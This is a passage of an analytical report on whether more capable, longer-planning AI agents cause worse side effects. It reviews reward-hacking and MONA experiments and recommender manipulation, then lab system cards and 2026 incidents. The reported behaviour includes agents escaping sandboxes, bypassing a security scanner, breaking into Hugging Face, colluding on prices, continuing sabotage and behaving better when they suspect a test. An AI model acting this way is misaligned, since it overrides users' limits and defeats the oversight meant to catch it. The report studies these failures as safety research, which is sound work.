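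The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a formal decision by their institutions. AI as Normal Technology interprets similar surveys differently. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Neither set of figures measures how often people let an AI system act without approval. Still, the most aggressive adopters probably do matter most for the severity of the worst accidents, because one careless power grid operator can cause severe damage even if thousands of hospitals are cautious.

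Capable agents also gain access that nobody gave them. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm even while organisations are slow to adopt AI. They are writing about human misuse, but the same applies to an agent that breaks into a system by itself.

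They argue that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right values, and that this does not seem particularly hard. Operators can audit a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards and follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. On this view, people still choose an agent's permissions, however capable it is.

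External tests of an early version of Mythos Preview partly support this reply. The model was very good at escaping sandboxes that had known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. An agent's reach therefore depends partly on routine maintenance. This is only one test, and the model's performance across the external tests was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

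People who decide how much access and autonomy to give a model also need to know the risks. Anthropic admits that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed early versions of Mythos Preview internally, because its automated tests poorly reproduced long sessions on networked computers. It now urges its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) concludes that developers should rely less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

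The AI Futures Project accepts that such controls are valuable, but expects them to work only while AI systems remain close to human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether permissions will still constrain much more capable agents than about today's permissions.

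The people who grant access are often not the people it endangers. Verma and Tkeshelashvili criticise the mountaineering analogy for this reason. A client can decline a dangerous climb, so they instead compare the public to passengers on a plane in which AI is the engine. A patient, for example, has no say in which agents the hospital's software supplier connects to its servers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend strengthening poorly defended systems such as hospitals, schools and power grids, for example by paying people to find and report security flaws. Stronger defences would limit some of the damage from a break-in by a criminal or a company's own agent, but would do little against an agent that already has permission to delete records.

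## Experiments that vary capability or planning horizon and measure the harm

More capable models usually get more access, so it is hard to tell from deployment records how much harm comes from capability itself. In an experiment, researchers can keep the objective and environment fixed, change one ability and measure the damage. Many of these experiments measure reward hacking, so their results apply only indirectly to side effects.

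### Stronger agents with the same flawed reward

This line of experiments began with *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a true reward that represented what people want, but trained the agents on proxy rewards that differed from it in one respect. They then enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 while keeping the task and proxy fixed.

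| Task | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Does the true reward fall in larger agents? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
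| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes | No |

Four of the nine proxies include the right things but give one of them too little weight, and only one of these four lowered the true reward. The other five leave something out, replace it, measure it in only one place or add a penalty. All five lowered the true reward except the one that added a penalty for shooting. Nine proxies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument that the things an objective omits are the ones at risk.

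The clearest sudden change happened in a highway simulation where self-driving cars join human-driven traffic from a ramp. People want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving cars, which slows the main road slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop them on the ramp. This raised the average speed by letting the main road flow freely, but the average journey became much longer because people were stuck on the ramp.

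A hypothetical example may explain why the change is sudden. Suppose 18 cars are on the main road and two are on the ramp. If both ramp cars merge, all 20 cars travel at 80 km/h. If both stop, the other 18 travel at 100 km/h, and the average over all 20 rises to 90. But if one stops and the other merges, traffic on the main road still slows to 80 and the average falls to 76. An agent that improves in small steps gains nothing by stopping only one car, so it may need more capacity or luck to find the harmful plan of stopping both.

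The highway result is closer to reward hacking than to a side effect, since short journeys were the purpose of the task. The epidemic and diabetes results are better examples of side effects. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier in the epidemic, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But they acted when the public could see few signs of infection, and the proxy didn't include the political damage. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At the prices the researchers used, $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. In both tasks the larger agents did the rewarded job better, and the harm was fairly mild.

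Pan and his colleagues also varied capability in three other ways:

- Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, with a proxy that had been harmless when only network size changed.
- Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.
- More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward at a similar proxy reward.

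Checking the proxies in advance would have given little warning, because in most cases the proxy correlated positively with the true reward, even in agents that went on to exploit the difference. The researchers also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three methods they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing scores 50 percent.

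*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes later research by Gao and colleagues that found a similar rise and fall in models trained with human feedback. Performance on a trusted reward peaked and then declined as training optimized a learned proxy more strongly. This supports the finding about training time. Neither this research nor the original experiments show that planning is responsible, because none of them varied the planning horizon. The agents also learned by trial and error, without an explicit world model.

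### The same reward with a longer horizon

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shortened the horizon over which they trained an agent to maximise reward. They studied multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through several actions that would not have earned it separately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also reinforces the earlier actions that made it possible. With their method, MONA, each action is reinforced only by its own immediate reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

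Their most precise test uses a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that behaves as intended delivers one box. But an agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver both. The researchers calculated the highest-scoring behaviour for planning horizons from 1 to 50 moves. The agent had an exact model of the grid at every horizon, so differences in prediction accuracy could not affect the result.

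Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. A simplified example that leaves out the overseer's judgement shows why. In this example, the intended plan takes 5 moves and scores 0.95. Blocking the camera and delivering both boxes takes 15 moves and scores 1.85, with the first box going in at move 10. An agent with a horizon below 5 moves sees no reward and doesn't learn the task. Between 5 and 14 moves, the intended plan scores best, and from 15 moves the agent blocks the camera. The safe range would be wider if blocking took longer, and the researchers did find that agents could safely have longer horizons when blocking the camera required more boxes.

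At short horizons, the overseer's judgement substitutes for the agent's own planning. When that judgement was accurate, an agent that optimised only one move ahead still did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to the judgement, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well.

For a version with neural networks, Heath reports figures taken from the released data. The ordinary agent hacked its reward in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent, while the MONA agent never hacked its reward and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath describes the ordinary agent as optimising only the environment's reward, whereas the MONA agent also received approval based on an ideal policy, so the planning horizon may not explain the entire difference.

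Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward if the tests were valid and a larger one if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests.

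The second task comes closer to measuring a side effect. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while cash flow matched it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher by writing more negative summaries for applicants of some nationalities. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions but not the MONA model's. The longer horizon led the model to discriminate by nationality, and a monitor of its summaries did not detect this.

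These are good causal results for the environments tested, but the researchers designed those environments to contain a profitable multi-step hack. They also built an auction in which they expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the bidders tried several ways of colluding without settling on any. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, which is plausible, but the result shows that a longer horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the harmful strategy.

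Even in theory, more foresight does not always make outcomes worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total, one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, and one that looks all the way to the end earns 91 again. Tests at only two or three horizons can therefore misrepresent the overall trend.

A short horizon also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise, such as "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a mistake. Other limits on optimisation involve the same trade-off. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and it doesn't protect against harm that takes a single action.

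The overseer's judgement must also be independent of actual outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model learned to influence that copy, and nationality affected decisions again. Heath tested approval from a small learned model in the camera task. The best version showed no reward hacking but behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of cases. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to show either behaviour.

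### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender system can raise engagement by showing people content they already like or by changing their preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one, which maximised engagement over time. Both served the same simulated users, whose preferences shifted in response to the content they expected to see.

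The researchers measured the side effect by valuing the chosen content according to each user's starting preferences. They also valued it according to the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, to approximate having no recommender. They then trained both types of recommender again with these two values added to the objective.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by undisturbed preferences |
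|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with added values | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with added values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

When engagement was the only objective, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31 percent and made the content worthless or worse by both other measures. When the objective included the added values, the far-sighted recommender did better than the short-sighted one on both of those measures. The longer horizon therefore increased the side effect under the first objective and reduced it under the second. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers judged the recommenders on the same values they had trained them to pursue. The reversal in the horizon's effect is more informative, because each comparison was between a short-sighted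 and a far-sighted recommender with the same objective.

The study also includes a comparison of world models. The far-sighted recommenders in the table trained on the true simulated users. Two more trained on a model of those users learned from 7,500 past interaction histories. With engagement as the only objective, the recommender trained on this imperfect model achieved less engagement, 6.40, and did more harm. Its content was worth −1.24 by starting preferences and −1.83 by undisturbed ones. Better information about users went with less harm here, even though the objective ignored the harm. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence that better prediction does not always make a flawed objective more dangerous.

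The learned model also underestimated the damage. It predicted that this last recommender's content would score 1.48 when judged by users' undisturbed preferences, but the true score was −1.83. A company relying on that forecast would have thought the recommender was helping its users. The model still ranked the two recommenders with the added values above the two without them, so its forecasts could have helped the company choose among them despite the error.

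Carroll and colleagues deliberately created conditions that rewarded manipulation. Their simulated users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to engage. Real preferences are more complicated, and changing them might increase engagement less. The small reported errors reflect variation between simulated users, not between repeated training runs. The experiment shows that a longer horizon can cause this side effect, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect on real platforms.

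### Better predictors that plan worse

To test the effect of a better world model, researchers first need to know what makes a model better for planning. Two studies from August 2026 show that prediction accuracy can be a poor guide. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested LeWorldModel in a simulated arena of two rooms joined by a door. The planner uses the model to predict the results of many action sequences and chooses the one predicted to end nearest the goal.

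Singh compared three versions of the model on the same 50 episodes for each distance. The prediction error in the table is relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better.

| Version | One-step prediction error | Reached goals 25 steps away | Reached goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
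| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

The versions that predicted more accurately reached nearby goals more often, but the least accurate version, an early one, was by far the best at reaching distant goals. The two more accurate versions tended to overshoot. With a limit of 50 steps, they finished further from distant goals on average than an agent that moved at random. Accuracy may not be the cause, because the early version also used one past frame instead of three, and Singh trained each of his versions only once.

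Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced the problem to how the planner scores outcomes. The planner measures the distance to the goal within the model's internal representation. This distance stops growing once the agent is about 80 units away, and beyond about 120 units it shrinks, so moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. Singh replaced this distance with a learned estimate of how many steps the agent would need and left the world model unchanged. Success on distant goals rose from 26 to 98 percent.

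With a simpler replacement score based on the agent's estimated position, this version reached 88 percent and the original developers' less accurate version reached 70 percent. This suggests that better prediction helps once the score is sound. The comparison covers only two models because Singh did not report results for the early version with either new score.

The arena contains nothing an agent could damage, and Singh measured only whether the agent reached its goal, so the results don't show whether the better planner would cause more or fewer side effects. They do show that researchers shouldn't use prediction accuracy as a stand-in for planning ability, because they might compare the wrong agents, and that a better score can greatly increase what an agent achieves with the same world model.

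Singh trained the step estimate on real images, but the planner applies it to imagined outcomes. This raised the estimate's error by 74 percent with the original developers' less accurate model and by 3 percent with the corrected version. A harm score used as a safety constraint could fail in the same way if it were trained on real accidents and then applied to a planner's imperfect predictions. These experiments don't show how often that would happen.

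### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments records side effects for every combination of planning horizon and world-model quality. Carroll and colleagues come closest, with three of the four combinations. Turner and colleagues recorded side effects in their tests of impact penalties, but they compared a nine-step planner with a perfect model to an agent with no model, so planning horizon and model quality changed together.

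A better experiment could use a simulated office network. The agent would have to move a service to a new server before a deadline, while other teams' databases, backups and disk space remained within reach. Researchers would vary five things independently:

- The planner looks 1, 5, 25 or 125 steps ahead.
- Its predictions about the task are accurate or faulty.
- Its predictions about everything else on the network are accurate or faulty.
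- Its objective covers only the task, or also includes a charge for damage.
- Its permissions cover only its own project, or also the shared servers.

The two kinds of prediction need separate settings because an agent can know its task well and still be unable to foresee its side effects. Researchers should also keep the number of candidate plans equal across horizons, since a planner that looks further ahead often examines more of them. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the horizon or the amount of search caused a difference in harm.

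After each run, the researchers would restore the network and record every unwanted change, the hours needed to repair it, the number of people affected and whether it could be repaired. They would report the rate of unwanted changes separately from their severity, and the worst cases as well as the average. They would also need to compare runs in which the agent completed the task, because an agent that does nothing would appear harmless.

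The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Planning makes side effects worse | With the task-only objective, severity rises with the planning horizon, especially when predictions about the task are accurate |
| Better prediction makes them avoidable | With the charge for damage, severity falls when predictions about the rest of the network are accurate |
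| Long tasks fail through incoherence | Damage varies between repeated runs and depends on the number of actions taken more than on the planning horizon |
| Access decides severity | Wider permissions increase severity far more than a longer horizon or better predictions do |

The first two predictions could both be correct, because they concern different objectives. Carroll and colleagues' results already point that way for simulated users.

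The design has 64 combinations. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that happens once in 1,000 runs, researchers would need about 3,000 runs of each combination, or 192,000 in total. That is easy with a simple planner but expensive with a language model, so they could first use the planner to find the combinations where severity changes most, then repeat only those with language models.

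Since language models have no horizon setting, researchers could give a model a simulator and limit how many steps ahead it can simulate. But Qian and colleagues found that models often misuse such a simulator, so researchers would have to check that the extra look-ahead actually changed the model's decisions. If it didn't, equal damage at every setting would not be evidence about the effect of planning.

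## How the rate and severity of harmful actions change between model generations

Most major AI models come with a system card, a document in which the developer reports safety test results, often alongside an earlier model's. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of planning, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in training, skills and foresight at once. But the tests cover agents that people use, and one test scores how severe the damage is separately from how often it happens.

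### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but that these actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of earlier, less capable models.

There is fairly good evidence that the rate of harmful actions fell. In one test, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody to ask. A second AI model simulates the computer's responses. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3 percent of the time. It was ineffective another 0.5 percent of the time, meaning that it gave up at the first difficulty or refused before it had found a real obstacle. Both figures were the lowest of any model in the test, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The combined failure rate was 0.8 percent, but more than half of those failures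 were excessive caution, which is not a side effect.

Anthropic also cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 continue them. Mythos Preview was less destructive whichever of the two models had produced the original session, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model that was. The test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

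The evidence on severity consists mainly of incidents inside the company:

- A researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. It ended all similar evaluations on the server, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- The model prepared some code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public web page, which the employee had not wanted.
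- In a test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, and then published details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked for.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of them, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model that predated some of the company's most effective training changes. Anthropic has not seen the final version behave as badly, although it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

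These incidents are weaker evidence than the figures on rate. Anthropic didn't score the damage or compare the incidents with a similar list for Opus 4.6. Ending everyone's evaluations takes no special skill, so an older model with the same permissions could have done it. The escape is a better example of capability making a side effect worse, because a model that couldn't escape would have had nothing to publish. Training may also have removed mostly minor accidents, which would raise average severity without making any single accident worse.

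Incidents also became more frequent, which Anthropic attributes mainly to wider use of the model and partly to worse behaviour in the earlier versions. Those versions still appeared less risky than Opus 4.6 in tests of the model's decisions, so wider use is the clearer explanation.

### How much growth cancels a lower rate

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. The assessment covers misaligned actions that could contribute to very serious harm later, and leaves out honest mistakes, so it applies to only some side effects. But it describes the same combination of a better-behaved model and a higher total risk. For expected harm, the condition is simple:

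$$\frac{\text{new expected harm}}{\text{old expected harm}} = \frac{\text{growth in runs} \times \text{growth in harm per event}}{\text{fall in rate}}$$

Suppose an older model failed the simulated test 25 percent of the time and a newer one failed 0.8 percent of the time, a roughly 31-fold drop. Expected harm would return to its old level if the number of runs multiplied by the harm per failure grew 31-fold. For example, a company that ran the new model ten times as often would reach that level if each failure did about three times as much harm.

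A single type of accident can account for the whole factor. If 32 similar evaluations were running when the researcher asked the model to end one, it wrongly ended 31. If an older model's typical mistake would have wrongly ended only one, the harm per event is 31 times larger, and the lower rate of harmful actions does not reduce total harm even if use stays the same.

The 31-fold fall is only an illustration. Anthropic charts the older models' scores without giving the numbers, and a comparison of side effects should count only destructive actions, not excessive caution. The test is also designed to tempt the model, so its rates don't show how often accidents happen in ordinary work.

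In ordinary work the rates look much smaller, partly because Anthropic counts them differently. Its automated monitoring found Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single model outputs). A long coding session may contain hundreds of completions. If each of 200 completions had an independent 0.01 percent chance of an attempt, about 2 percent of sessions would include at least one. A company running 10,000 such sessions a week would see attempts in about 200 of them, though many would fail or do no damage.

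### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic improved its method for the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. The result is the most direct evidence so far that severity can rise between generations. Anthropic again cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action, but this time it let each model take up to eight further actions in a simulated copy of the original environment. Because models tend to repeat their own mistakes, the company used sessions from several Claude models and averaged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 rated each run from 0 to 10 on several scales, including the scope of the impact, which it rated only for runs with at least one destructive action.

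| Mythos 5 compared with | Likelihood of a destructive action | Scope of the impact when one occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About the same | Larger |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Higher | Larger, by a wider margin |

Mythos 5 was more likely to change shared databases, while Mythos Preview was more likely to change code on one person's machine. Mythos 5 also got around safety guardrails more often and went further beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression, but notes that it flags destructive behaviour in only 1 to 2 percent of sessions.

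This comparison avoids two problems with the evidence on Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was destructive at least as often as the other two models, whereas training that only removed small accidents would have lowered the rate. Every model continued from the same sessions in the same simulated environments, so wider permissions can't explain the larger accidents either. The cause was therefore something about the model itself.

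The difference between the models may not come from planning. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as overeager compared with Opus 4.8, and an agent can exceed its instructions without looking far ahead. Eight actions also leave little room for a long plan. The test can't distinguish foresight from a greater willingness to exceed instructions unless it also measures how far ahead each model plans.

The severity of the three models' accidents follows their cybersecurity skill more closely than their release order. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as finding ways to exploit software flaws, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Its accidents were also the widest in scope, followed by Mythos Preview's and then Opus 4.8's. Release order doesn't explain how often the models took destructive actions either, since Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but took fewer. Three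 models from one company are too few to establish a trend, especially since Anthropic trained them differently.

A more active agent also has more opportunities to cause harm. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, gave Claude Fable 5 a vending-machine business in competition with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, none of which intervened in the test. Fable 5 was the only agent to initiate price fixing. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 and colluded more than twice as often per email, which implies about twelve times as much collusion in total. Andon Labs told the agents that only the most profitable businesses would survive, and did not mention customers, who would pay the higher prices.

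### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's recent models show no steady trend. The *GPT-5.6* system card includes a test of whether models avoid destroying data by accident. In his review *GPT-5.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called avoiding such accidents "a scary place to see performance going backwards". He welcomed OpenAI's decision to train the protection into the model and depend less on written instructions.

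GPT-5.6 Sol also took more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5 in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, according to the security company NeuralTrust. OpenAI uses this level for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring systems or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

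The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that it was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, when browsing the web or using a workplace computer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many cases of higher-severity misbehaviour. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds a test based on the break-in at Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks something outside its authorised target.

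The table gives the figures for the last two of these tests. The counts of severe cases come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe cases in simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| OpenAI: runs that went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

In the first row, severe cases fall from about 13 per 10,000 tasks with Sol to about 6 with Astra, assuming both models did all 54,218 tasks. If the cases are independent, the difference is too large to be chance. However, if users gave Astra slightly more than twice as many tasks, the number of severe cases would return to Sol's level. The count also doesn't show whether the remaining cases were milder. In one, Astra used a service's credentials to read private messages, and in another it changed a script to avoid a safeguard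 on a live system. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer flags overall.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, so one attack can damage many organisations.

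This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra never went beyond its authorised target. One possible reason is that an attack takes skill as well as willingness. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that it succeeds. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30 percent of runs, and the more skilled model succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts and the other in 20 percent. The more skilled model would cause more harm, completing an attack in 24 percent of runs compared with 6 percent for the other, even though both are equally willing to attack.

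This can't be the whole explanation, because models equally willing to overstep should have had similar results in OpenAI's test, where Sol overstepped about half the time and Astra never did. The scenarios may also matter, since OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, while AISI's involved open-source maintainers. A model might learn to respect limits in situations that resemble a known failure without learning to respect them elsewhere. Socket similarly concludes that Astra's good results in OpenAI's tests don't establish that it will stay within scope in every environment.

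The observed rate of zero also has a margin of error. If OpenAI had run 100 tests without seeing Astra attack anything outside the permitted target, a true rate of up to about 3 percent would still be consistent with the result. At 3 percent, 10,000 similar tasks would lead to about 300 such attacks.

### Whether the tests are comparable

Most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell the models. These companies choose which tests to run and publish, and they can train a model on the kinds of failure a test covers. The disagreement over Astra shows why outside tests are valuable, but their results also depend on the setting. When AISI ran seven models on the same simulated networks in July 2026, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and Sol took the other two, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026).

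Tests also change between generations, which can distort comparisons. In one type of test, a model receives a record in which it appears to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, and testers see whether it continues. This affects severity because a model that stops after one bad action does less damage than one that carries on. In April, outside testers found that a late version of Mythos Preview continued in 7 percent of cases. In June, AISI used more realistic scenarios and found that the released version of Mythos Preview continued in 2 percent of cases and Mythos 5 in 14 percent. The like-for-like increase was therefore sevenfold, but comparing the June figure for Mythos 5 with the April figure for Mythos Preview would make it look like a doubling.

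A model may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found evidence that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. If the same share applied to the test of destructive actions, and the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, its overall failure rate of 0.3 percent would correspond to about 0.42 percent when it was not suspicious. This correction is modest, but it would be larger if suspicion were more common in the most tempting scenarios.

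Later models are better at recognising tests. AISI showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an artificial reproduction, and asked which was real. Mythos 5 was right in 84 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Mythos 5, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for the kinds of situation Anthropic tested.

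Short tests may miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview from wide internal use for 24 hours while its staff tested it, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when employees used the model under monitoring. The eight-action limit in the Mythos 5 test has a similar weakness. Anthropic chose it because, in early trials, fewer than 2 percent of runs took their first destructive action after the eighth step. But each run started just before a point where a model had previously done something destructive, so the trials provide little evidence about accidents that develop over hundreds of steps.

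A LessWrong post about Astra's system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects more broadly to judging a model's alignment by how often it misbehaves on everyday tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection is fair if the conclusion is about rare disasters, because a model could cause half as many ordinary accidents while becoming more likely to cause a disaster too rare to show up in 54,000 tasks. It matters less to someone who wants to know how often a coding agent will delete the wrong files.

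The developers also have no common scale for severity. Anthropic scores the scope of an impact from 0 to 10, OpenAI counts actions at or above a severity level, and AISI reports how often a model carries out attacks that nobody asked for. Deleting one customer's cloud storage and disabling monitoring for a whole company can both count as one action at OpenAI's level 3, although the second might leave thousands of people exposed for weeks. Readers could check whether Astra's 34 severe cases did less damage than Sol's 73 if they had the number of people affected and the hours of repair for each flagged action.

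## What the incidents of 2026 show about planning and access

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computer systems, mostly during tests in which developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. For each incident, we can ask what the agent's task was, what it reached or damaged, how many steps that took, and whether a weaker model with the same access would have done it. The last question is the most useful for separating the effects of planning from those of access, but we can come close to answering it for only a few incidents.

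### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour of trying, the model found a way out and published its work.

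Earlier models gave up on the public submission when the sandbox blocked them. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the task and restrictions were the same and only the more capable model caused the side effect. But OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, which doesn't require planning further ahead. If each attempt to leave a sandbox has a small chance of success, an agent that makes 200 attempts is far more likely to get out than one that stops after three, even if neither plans beyond its next attempt.

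The damage was small but permanent. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The contestants presumably benefited, so the harm was mainly to OpenAI, which lost control over when to publish its research.

In another session, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that every step in a long session can look acceptable even when the steps together produce a result nobody would approve. A monitor that checks one action at a time may miss this harm, so long chains of actions are more dangerous even when no single step is dangerous.

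OpenAI paused access to the model while it improved the training and monitoring. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember kept the model within bounds for longer. Some of the failures may therefore have come from forgetting a rule, which fits the account of long tasks as a series of slips better than it fits planning. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures with the new safeguards, the safeguards missed only minor misaligned actions. In one, the model responded to some stuck processes by running a command to end every process it had permission to end on that machine. A far less capable agent could have made the same mistake, which had no effect because the command timed out.

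### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was instructed to use only one specified flaw. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

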